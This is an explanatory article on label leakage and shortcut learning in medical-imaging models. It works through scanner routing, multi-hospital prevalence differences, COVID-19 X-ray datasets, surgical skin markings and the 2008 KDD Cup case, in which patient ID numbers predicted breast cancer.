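# Label leakage through scanner identity and data collection, and when a predictive shortcut is acceptable

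## The cancer-scan example and the terms needed to discuss it

Label leakage is a fault in a machine-learning model's training data. The way people collected or prepared the data puts information about the correct answer into the model's inputs, and the model comes to depend on it. Medical imaging is prone to this fault because hospitals do not assign scans at random. A doctor who suspects cancer may order a different examination on a different machine, and those choices leave traces in the image file. A model that uses these traces can score well at detecting cancer with very little ability to recognise tumours.

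Such models learn from past cases. A developer gathers records whose outcomes are already known, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those outcomes. The outcome is called the label. In cancer detection, the label is whether the patient has cancer. Google defines a feature as an input attribute used for prediction, such as whether an email contains the recipient's name when the task is to catch spam. In a table of patient records, the features are the columns, such as age or blood pressure. For a scan, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. A neural network builds its own features from these values, and nobody has a list of what those features are.

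Chip Huyen's textbook *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) explains leakage with an imagined model that predicts whether a CT scan (a cross-sectional image computed from X-rays) shows signs of lung cancer. The developer obtains scans from hospital A, deletes the doctors' diagnoses from the data and trains the model. It does very well on other scans from hospital A but poorly on scans from hospital B. After a long investigation, she learns that when doctors at hospital A think a patient has lung cancer, they send that patient to a more advanced machine, which produces slightly different images. The model had learned to rely on this difference, which doesn't help at hospital B because that hospital sends patients to its machines at random.

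In Huyen's example, the model fails at hospital B because of a change in routing, the process that decides which patient goes to which machine. It would fail even if hospital B owned the same two types of scanner as hospital A. The model would recognise the advanced machine as easily as before, but at hospital B the choice of machine is unrelated to whether the patient has cancer. Unfamiliar equipment can cause a similar drop in the score, but that is a different problem that needs a different fix.

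An exercise in Google's online machine-learning course describes a similar failure, but with tabular data instead of images. The model predicts whether a new hospital patient has cancer from age, gender, prior conditions, vital signs, test results, heredity and the name of the hospital. It performs extremely well on the test data and terribly on new patients. Some hospitals specialise in cancer, so the model learned to give the hospital's name a heavy weight. But the model was meant to diagnose people before they were assigned to a hospital, so most new patients had no hospital name yet.

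The software raised no error about the missing name and kept producing probabilities with one of its most important inputs blank. A transcript of a Google Cloud version of the lesson, *Right and wrong decisions*, explains that the model treated the missing name as an empty string, which it could process like any other word absent from its vocabulary.

Both stories are teaching examples without patient counts, scores or named hospitals, so they illustrate a mechanism but are not evidence of how common or damaging it is. Documented cases include a 2008 breast-cancer competition in which patient numbers predicted cancer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes another, a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly,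 for example from a metal token visible in the image, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Huyen introduces the CT example with COVID-19 models that *MIT Technology Review* described in 2021. One had learned to predict severe illness from whether the patient was lying down, because sicker patients were more likely to be scanned that way. Others had learned to use the typeface in which certain hospitals marked their images.

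### Tests and scores

Developers cannot test a model on future patients, so they hold back part of their existing data and test on that instead. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption behind this practice, which is that results on held-out records indicate what to expect on new data as long as the underlying distribution does not change. An internal test uses held-out records from the same collection, while an external test uses records from a different collection, such as another hospital's.

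Hospital A's internal test could not have exposed the scanner problem. The advanced machine is associated with cancer about as strongly in the held-out scans as in the training scans, because the same doctors assigned both groups of patients to machines. A rule that predicts cancer from the machine used would therefore pass the test. Google's exercise makes the same point by specifying that the developer kept the training and test sets carefully apart.

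This sets leakage from data collection apart from a more familiar kind, in which test records influence training. Sasse and colleagues cite a study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain images. The journal retracted the study because its feature selection leaked information and produced an overfitted model. Huyen gives the example of a patient whose two lung scans, taken a week apart, are split between the training and test sets. Careful splitting prevents these problems but not leakage through the scanner, because even if a developer keeps each patient on one side of the split, patients on both sides will still have been scanned on the same two machines for the same reasons.

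The Google Cloud transcript has an example from literary studies that falls between the two. Researchers tried to predict the politics of eighteenth-century authors from their metaphors for the mind. They first split the sentences at random, so each author appeared in both the training and test data, and the results were suspiciously good. When they split the data by author instead, accuracy fell to a more believable level. The course concludes that a modeller who would not give the model a person's name should not let the name in implicitly either. A scanner's identity can enter a cancer model in the same way, without any field that names it.

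The usual metric for such models is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with cancer receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without it receive 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with cancer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

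The AUC measures only how well a model ranks the scans, regardless of which features produced the ranking. Google's course advises developers who see an "amazing" figure such as 0.99 to look for features that leak the label. That is sensible, but it catches only the crude cases. If scanner identity raised a mediocre model's AUC from 0.75 to 0.85, most teams would probably be pleased and not look for leakage.

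### Shortcuts, confounders and the file header

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training data. Some of the rest fit it only by overfitting, which means they rely on peculiarities of the training examples, and these fail an internal test. Of the rules that pass the internal test, some also perform well on systematically different data, as the intended solution does, and the rest are shortcuts.

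Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve this task. The network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures doesn't reveal which one the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used position. Nothing in the training data marked this as the wrong choice. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people usually have clear expectations.

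For hospital A, "advanced machine, therefore cancer" is a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule the model has learned, whereas leakage is a property of the data, so a dataset may leak the label through the scanner even if a particular model does not use that information. Collecting more data does not reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and ten times as many scans from hospital A would reflect the same routing.

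A confounder is a variable that influences both of the things being studied, so that they move together without one causing the other. Sasse and colleagues name age and sex as common candidates in clinical work. At hospital A, a history of heavy smoking would be a confounder because it raises the risk of lung cancer and also makes a doctor more suspicious, and so more likely to choose the advanced machine. The machine is not a confounder in this strict sense, because it does not cause cancer. The disease causes symptoms, the symptoms make a doctor suspicious, and that suspicion influences the choice of machine, which affects how the image looks. Imaging researchers often call the scanner or the hospital a confounder anyway, meaning that it is correlated with the label and also affects the image.

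Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file contains the pixel values and a header, which is a list of named fields that can include the patient's identifier, the date, the hospital, and the scanner's manufacturer, model and settings. The header therefore often shows the acquisition source, meaning the scanner, hospital, department, period or batch that the record came from. These fields are easy to delete, but deleting them would not have helped in Huyen's example, because the model identified the machine from the image itself. The typefaces in the COVID-19 scans were also part of the image. Such traces are called collection artefacts because they come from how people gathered, marked, exported or stored the data rather than from the patient's disease.

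### Why "not available in production" does not cover the scanner

Textbooks often define leakage as training on information that the model won't have when it is in use. Huyen describes it as a form of the label getting into the features when the same information "is not available during inference", which is when the trained model makes predictions. O'Reilly's *Data Leakage*, a chapter for working data scientists, also describes it as training on data or metadata that won't be available at the prediction stage. Google's course gives the practical rule of training only on features that will be available when the model is serving users. Its example is an online shop that predicts the day's revenue from that day's number of customers, which nobody knows until the day is over.

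The hospital name fails this test because it is in the training data but missing for new patients. Information about the scanner is still available for new patients, so the scanner passes. The CT scan's header may name the machine, and the pixels carry its imprint. If hospital A installs the model and its doctors keep routing patients as before, the correlation the model learned in training will still hold, and the model will probably score about as well as it did in the internal test.

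Huyen's definition of leakage therefore does not quite fit her example. It would fit if hospital B lacked the information in the imprint whether or not its scans carry the imprint, and this may be what she means when she writes that the model has no information to rely on there. But then the same model with the same training data would have leakage if hospital B bought it and none if hospital A kept it, which is odd if leakage is a fault in the data. The definition of a shortcut has a related gap. It correctly implies that the rule will fail when routing changes, but it does not address whether hospital A may use the rule until then.

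A second objection in the Google Cloud transcript is that the hospital name cannot plausibly be causally related to the label. This seems wrong. Patients are at the cancer hospital because they have cancer, or because someone thinks they do, so the disease affects which hospital they attend. It affects which scanner is used in the same way. Much accepted medical evidence is also an effect of disease, such as a tumour's shadow on a scan.

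The two examples also set different tasks, which affects whether the choice of scanner counts as evidence. Huyen's model is meant to detect signs of cancer in the *scan*, and the choice of machine is not such a sign. Google's is meant to predict whether the *patient* has cancer. If an experienced doctor was worried enough to book the better scanner, that is evidence that the patient has cancer, though it is less clear whether the model should get credit for detecting that worry. Sasse and colleagues avoid the question of availability by defining leakage as "illegitimate" information entering the training process. This definition covers the scanner but depends on the meaning of "illegitimate", which other researchers have tried to define formally.

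Huyen warns that when a new feature sharply improves a model, either the feature is really good or it contains leaked information about the label. The improvement looks the same in both cases, so the strength of the correlation cannot show which it is. Identifiers can be legitimate features. For spam filters, Huyen rules out a comment's ID number because it cannot generalise, but allows that the commenter's username might be useful. A username is informative because a person tends to keep behaving in the same way, whereas a scanner's identity is informative because of how people assign patients to scanners, which can change.

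## How equipment comes to carry the diagnosis

Huyen's story has no patient counts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose hospital A scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. Its doctors send 90 of those 100 to the advanced scanner. They also send 90 of the 900 patients without cancer, because their suspicions are often wrong. Everyone else goes to the standard scanner.

| Invented example, hospital A | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Prevalence |
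|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced scanner | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Standard scanner | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Both | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Prevalence is the share of patients in a group who have the disease. Knowing only which machine scanned a patient changes the estimated chance that the patient has the disease from 10% to either 50% or 1.2%.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing how often a finding occurs in patients with the disease by how often it occurs in those without it. The advanced scanner is used for 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others, so its ratio is 9. The standard scanner's percentages are reversed, so its ratio is 1/9.

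A rule that uses only the scanner gives a high score to everyone on the advanced machine and a low score to everyone else. Pairing each of the 100 patients with cancer with each of the 900 without gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The patient with cancer scores higher in 90 × 810 = 72,900 pairs and lower in 10 × 90 = 900. The other 16,200 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (72,900 + 8,100) / 90,000 = 0.90, which many developers would consider good for a cancer detector.

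Now suppose hospital B has the same two scanners and also has room for 180 patients on the advanced one, but assigns patients at random. On average, the advanced scanner gets 18 of the 100 patients with cancer and 162 of the 900 without. Prevalence is then 10% on both scanners, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the AUC of the scanner rule is 0.50.

### Combining the scanner with the anatomy

A real model also has the image of the lungs. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence, and it is simplest to write in terms of odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. A prevalence of 10% is odds of 1/9.

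posterior odds = prior odds × ratio from anatomy × ratio from scanner

Suppose a shadow appears in 60% of patients with cancer and 15% of the others, a ratio of 4. Based on the anatomy alone, a patient with the shadow has odds of 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a 31% chance of cancer. If the scan came from the advanced machine, the odds rise to 4/9 × 9 = 4, or 80%. If it came from the standard machine, they fall to 4/9 × 1/9 = 4/81, or 4.7%. A patient without the shadow who was scanned on the advanced machine has a 32% chance. So a model that uses both kinds of evidence ranks a scan without the shadow from the advanced machine far above a scan with the shadow from the standard one.

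At hospital A this ranking is correct, and training reinforces it. The shadow alone gives an AUC of 0.73, and the shadow and scanner together give 0.94. If hospital B then uses the same model, the AUC falls to 0.66, which is lower than the shadow alone would give. The scanner doesn't help predict the diagnosis there, but the model still multiplies or divides the odds by 9 depending on which scanner was used.

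Multiplying the ratios is only right if the shadow and the choice of scanner are independent given the diagnosis. Among patients with cancer, those with the shadow must be as likely to go to the advanced machine as those without it, and the same must hold among patients without cancer. This probably isn't true in most hospitals. If a doctor booked the advanced machine because an earlier X-ray showed a shadow, the shadow and the booking are partly the same evidence, and multiplying counts the shared part twice. In the extreme case, where doctors send exactly the patients with a shadow to the advanced machine, the scanner adds nothing once the shadow is known, so its ratio should be 1. The advanced machine may also reveal shadows that the standard one misses. A neural network can learn these dependencies from the data, so it doesn't have to multiply the ratios, but using the scanner still improves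 its predictions whenever the scanner adds information.

### Routing by suspicion or severity

Portable X-ray machines are a documented example similar to hospital A's advanced scanner. Patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department have their X-rays taken in bed, so the use of a portable machine is a sign of severe illness. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked at these machines at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 80% of X-rays with a recorded type were portable. Among the portable X-rays, pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the inpatient wards, which used Konica Minolta machines, and 32.8% in the emergency department, which used Fujifilm machines.

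Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, then the usual type of model for images, to tell the two departments apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. But knowing the department helps very little in predicting pneumonia here. The published counts imply that a rule using only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, because the two prevalences are fairly close and over 90% of these X-rays came from the wards. The department would be more useful to a model if patients with and without pneumonia were routed more differently. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model used the department. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) recounts stronger evidence of such use, from a hip-fracture model that fell to chance on a test set balanced for patient and hospital variables.

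### Pooling hospitals with different prevalence

The source of a scan can predict disease when a developer combines data from two hospitals with different disease rates, even if neither hospital routes its patients unevenly. Zech and colleagues mainly studied this effect, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% at the Indiana University network.

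A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Unlike an average, the pooled AUC can exceed both single-hospital AUCs because it also includes pairs in which the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and the network can rank most of those correctly by recognising the hospital.

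The pooled network scored 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays, which were not in its training data. This was well below its 0.931 on the internal test, but above the 0.725 and 0.756 scored by networks trained only on NIH or only on Mount Sinai X-rays. Pooling therefore made the internal test a poor predictor of performance at Indiana, but did not obviously make the model worse there. Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own, but neither did significantly worse at Indiana.

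The hospitals differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that prevalence was responsible. The researchers therefore built five artificial collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5% and was equal in men and women. The only intended difference was how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone was calculated from the stated prevalences, and the other two scores are the study's results.

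| Prevalence, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia is equally prevalent at the hospitals, the internal score and the external score, from Indiana, nearly match. As the difference in prevalence grows, whichever hospital has more pneumonia, the internal score rises and the Indiana score falls. This is good evidence that the network used the difference in prevalence. The evidence for the internal rise is stronger than for the fall at Indiana, which contributed only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the interval for the balanced collection, 0.645 to 0.819.

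Part of the original difference in prevalence may come from labeling rather than disease. For Mount Sinai's X-rays, the researchers used software that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. A hospital can therefore predict a label because of how people wrote and processed its reports, even if its patients are no sicker.

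### Positives from one place, negatives from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few hospitals had enough X-rays of infected patients to train a model, so developers collected positive images wherever they could and took negatives from large older collections. This is the most extreme form of pooling. If every patient with the disease comes from one source and every patient without it from another, the likelihood ratio for the source is infinite, and the model can classify every training case correctly without using the appearance of the lungs.

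DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the practice of taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources to see what such models learn, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from 262 patients, gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain.

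Performance also dropped when DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Valencian dataset and tested them on the first dataset. The Valencian dataset was supposed to be better because its positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team published both. But the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, and the two collections covered different periods, so sharing a region was evidently not enough to remove the differences.

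A drop on new data can have causes other than a shortcut, and the researchers checked some of them. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size did not explain it. Images taken from scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with normal-looking lungs. To allow for this, they counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

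X-ray technicians place small markers in the picture to distinguish left from right, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. The researchers also swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the marker. This shows that the model could rely on markers, but one pair of images is too few to measure how often it did.

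Testing on the second dataset did not expose every shortcut, because some work in both datasets. In both, patients with COVID-19 had their shoulders at a different height in the images than patients without it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. In their view, the half of the performance that was lost on the second dataset can't have come from such signs, and some of the rest may have come from positioning or the patient's sex.

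When source and disease are perfectly linked, training a model to ignore the source doesn't work, because the model would also have to ignore everything that predicts the disease. In a university article about the study (Allen School, 2021), Janizek says that techniques for milder cases fail when the association is perfect. DeGrave says in the same article that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The study is therefore evidence about how researchers built and evaluated models, and does not document harm to patients.

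Later work suggests that the problem came from how people assembled particular datasets and was not inevitable in COVID-19 imaging. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that could detect specific shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. The models found both differences in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Valencian positives. The two results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues had paired those positives with negatives from a different collection. The three datasets may still contain shortcuts that the models could not detect.

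CT models had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reports that one model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset, and warns about confounding whenever developers obtain scans for the two classes separately.

If a developer takes the negatives from before an outbreak and the positives from during it, the collection period can leak the label just as the collection site can. But a drop in performance over time is weak evidence of such a leak. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first dataset, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The patients, the disease and the equipment could all have changed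 between the two periods, and any of these changes could lower the AUC of a model that had never used a shortcut.

#### Adding outside cancers to a screening dataset

The COVID-19 mistake is tempting to repeat in breast screening. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, so screening datasets have few positives, and public collections of confirmed cancers are an easy way to get more. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding these cases helps. Their main dataset, from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, had 5,997 exams, of which 149 (about 2.5%) were suspicious enough to recall the patient. The paper gives 1.29%, which doesn't match its own counts.

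The researchers used an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, that others had already trained on mammograms. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. With the Newfoundland data alone, the classifier had an AUC of 0.737 on held-out Newfoundland exams. Adding positives from CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms, lowered this to 0.644. Adding positives from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film, instead lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the classifier caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. The researchers acknowledge that their significance tests are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the four views of each exam as independent.

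The negatives always came from Newfoundland, so any trace of an outside source identified a training image as positive. When the researchers used the same encoder to predict which dataset an image came from, the average AUC was 0.9998, even though they had cropped and normalised all the images in the same way. They conclude that the added cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

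Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They also tested the classifiers on mixed sets, where the negatives still came from Newfoundland but some of the positives came from the outside collections. A classifier that had learned to label outside cases as positive should have done very well on these sets. Even if outside cases made up only half of the positives, ranking all of them above the Newfoundland negatives would have given an AUC of about 0.82, but the actual scores were between 0.648 and 0.653.

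The change in the mix of positive cases could also explain the lower score. Each training batch contained 80 images, exactly 20 of them positive. About 100 of the suspicious Newfoundland exams were available for training, and the outside positives would have outnumbered them several times over. The classifier therefore saw far fewer of the subtle local cases it would face in the test, and many more of the obvious cancers common in the outside collections. The study shows convincingly that the combined data leaked the label and that adding positives lowered the score in this set-up, but it does not show that the leak caused the drop. It also used only one encoder, and a model that could adjust the encoder during training might behave differently.

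### Marks and treatments

Medical images sometimes show that a clinician was already suspicious. Dermatologists may draw on the skin beside a mole that worries them, for example before removing it, and the ink then appears in the photograph. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how these markings affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images of skin growths.

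The researchers photographed 130 moles (23 melanomas and 107 benign), first without ink and then with marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked photographs to show only the mole.

| | Melanomas caught, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This is better evidence than most comparisons between hospitals, because the moles were the same and only the ink changed. Specificity, the share of benign moles that the network correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC fell much less because the ink raised the scores of benign and malignant moles together. If the ink had multiplied every mole's odds by the same factor, the ranking would have stayed the same, and so would the AUC, but many benign moles would still have crossed the alarm threshold. A developer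 who looked only at the AUC could easily miss the drop in specificity.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because marks were more common in its melanoma training images. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the network's behaviour and did not count the marks in the training set. Cropping the images also led to fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked (3 instead of 17), so something else around the mole probably caused false alarms too.

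Leaving out benign moles doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) kept photographs with surgical marks because every lesion in its data was malignant and needed removal. It acknowledges a theoretical risk that clinicians had outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas. If so, the ink would carry information about how advanced a melanoma was, which is close to what the model was trying to predict.

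Visible signs of treatment can also reveal the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model could learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Since doctors everywhere use chest tubes, such a model might perform well in a test at another hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where it would tend to miss collapsed lungs that had not yet been treated.

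### Export and file preparation

The way people store, convert and combine files after a scan can also add information about the label. At Mount Sinai, the archive stored the emergency department's portable X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text on the image. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand, after their network had separated the departments perfectly. The inversion predicts pneumonia only because the emergency department and the wards had different patients.

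DeGrave and colleagues' positive images had a similar history. Many were figures cropped from scientific papers, and some still had arrows and annotations that authors had added to point out the disease, which the NIH negatives lacked. Toufah and colleagues found an even cruder leak in a public mammography dataset, where the width and height of the image files alone separated normal from suspicious exams almost perfectly.

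Standard preparation does not reliably remove such traces. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues isolated the breast in each image, blanked the background, turned every image to face the same way and rescaled its brightness, which would have removed ink, text and metal markers outside the breast. Their classifier still identified the source of nearly every image. They suggest that film grain, digitisation and different manufacturers' contrast settings left traces in the image of the breast itself, although differences in age and breast density between the three populations may also have contributed.

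## The 2008 breast-cancer competition in which patient numbers predicted cancer

The 2008 KDD Cup, part of the oldest data-mining competition, was about detecting breast cancer early. According to the call for participation, *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data* (Krishnapuram, 2008), Siemens Medical Solutions supplied the data, which came from breast X-rays. A team from IBM and Tel Aviv University won both tasks, partly because they noticed that a patient's identification number predicted whether she had cancer. They described this finding in *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) and *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009). The second report also covers a pneumonia competition they won the same year, whose data leaked the label in a different way.

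The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 (6.9%) had cancer. Each patient had four images, two of each breast. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious regions in the images, known as candidates, or about 60 per patient. Of these, 623 were malignant. For each candidate, entrants received its position and 117 numerical features, with no explanation of what the features measured. They also received the patient's number, which showed which candidates belonged to the same person.

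In the first task, entrants ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be malignant. The organisers assumed that radiologists would accept 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image, or about one per patient, and measured the share of patients with cancer that an entry found at those rates. A patient counted as found if the entry flagged at least one of her malignant candidates. The score was the area under the curve of this share between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, so the maximum was 0.1. A score of 0.08 means the entry found an average of 80% of the patients with cancer over this range.

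The second task was to produce the longest possible list of patients who were definitely healthy. The organisers had in mind a system that would save radiologists from examining these patients' images, so a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

### The ranges of patient numbers

Modellers don't normally treat a patient number as a feature. Rosset and colleagues credit their discovery to exploratory analysis, or looking through the data with few expectations. The numbers fell into three ranges with wide gaps between them, and cancer prevalence was 36% in the lowest range, 1% in the middle one and 1.7% in the highest. The team then saw that in the highest range, all 18 patients with cancer had numbers below 4,870,000, but only three healthy patients did. Splitting the range there left a group of over 1,000 patients, none of whom had cancer.

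| Patient number | Patients | With cancer | Prevalence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | about 91 | 36% | 7.6 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | about 4 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 81 |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

By Bayes' rule, a group's likelihood ratio is its odds of cancer divided by the odds among all patients. The odds are 36/64, or 0.56, in the first group and 118/1,594, or 0.074, among all patients, so the ratio is 7.6. This is not far below the ratio of 9 for the advanced scanner in the invented example of hospital A. The result is approximate because the published percentages imply about 114 cancers instead of 118, which would make the ratio 7.9.

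Ranking patients by these four groups alone would give an AUC of about 0.95 on the training data. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the team chose the boundary at 4,870,000 after seeing which patients had cancer. With only the three original ranges, the AUC would be about 0.86. But Perlich and colleagues report that the four groups also predicted cancer in the competition's test data, so the pattern was not due to chance in the training set. Patient numbers can still cause this problem in public data. Toufah and colleagues found that in one part of CMMD, the Chinese mammography collection, the serial number in the patient identifier predicted malignancy with a test AUC of 0.9926.

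### What the number was worth

To measure the effect on the first task, the team split the training patients into two halves, each with 59 cancer patients, then trained on one half and tested on the other. A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features, scored 0.0834 using the 117 image features. Adding the patient's group as a feature raised the score to 0.0882, meaning that the average share of cancer patients the classifier found rose from 83.4% to 88.2%. That is a gain of about three patients out of 59, and the report gives no margin of error.

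The team's final entry scored 0.0933 on the competition's test set, and the runner-up scored 0.089. The patient number may not explain the win by itself, because the team also averaged several classifiers trained on resampled data and reordered the top of the list so that it covered more patients. In their internal test, these changes together raised the score from 0.0882 to 0.0930, as much as the patient number had added. Perlich and colleagues claim only that the number had some influence on this task.

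Patient numbers rank patients well, but the gain was only 0.0048, partly because the first task required finding the malignant region and all of a patient's candidates share the same number. A rule based only on the group would have to choose at random among a patient's 60 or so candidates. With about one false alarm allowed per patient, a rough calculation puts its score below 0.05. The image features may also have contained some of the same information as the number, in which case the score of 0.0834 was itself inflated.

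The patient number made a large difference in the second task, which was about whole patients. Models that used it ranked everyone in the cancer-free group first, followed by some patients from the 100,000 to 500,000 range, and typically reached their first patient with cancer at around position 1,100. Models without it usually made their first error within about 200 patients. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients. The test set had 970 patients with numbers in the cancer-free range, so the team could have produced nearly the whole list without using any image features. Perlich and colleagues call the leak "clearly essential" to this entry and say it explains the huge gap between their result and the next best.

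Ruling out cancer this way was reasonable in a competition but would be alarming in a clinic. The group's true prevalence could be above zero even though none of its 1,023 patients had cancer. If it were 0.3%, a group of that size would have no cancers about 5% of the time, and another 970 patients would be expected to include about three. The list won, so it contained no patients with cancer, but this shows only that the test data came from the same collection as the training data. The rule would be meaningless at a hospital that numbered its patients differently.

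### Predicting the source without the cancers

Deleting the patient numbers or replacing them with random ones might not solve the problem, because patients from the same group might have other things in common. Perlich raised this doubt in a 2012 lecture after a student suggested using random numbers, according to the notes in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012).

Her team had already tested this in 2008. They reasoned that if the groups came from different sources, the 117 image features might also differ by source, for example through a slight difference in brightness.

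The team therefore trained a new classifier on the same features to predict which group of patient numbers a candidate came from, rather than whether it was malignant. They used only the non-cancerous candidates, 101,671 of the 102,294. The classifier identified candidates from the first group with an AUC of 0.865 and candidates from the large cancer-free group with an AUC of 0.75. The report gives no figures for the two groups in between.

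Excluding the malignant candidates rules out another explanation for a high AUC, that the classifier guessed the group by recognising tumours. About three-quarters of the patients with cancer were in the first group, so the AUC might otherwise have shown only that the features were good at revealing cancer, as intended. Including the malignant candidates would probably not have changed the AUC much, because they were only 0.6% of the total.

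The team describes excluding malignant regions, but not patients with cancer. Over a third of the patients in the first group had cancer, and the healthy regions of their breasts may have been included. If those regions tend to look different from the breasts of healthy women, the classifier could have used that difference. This seems unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.865, but repeating the test on healthy patients alone would have been cleaner.

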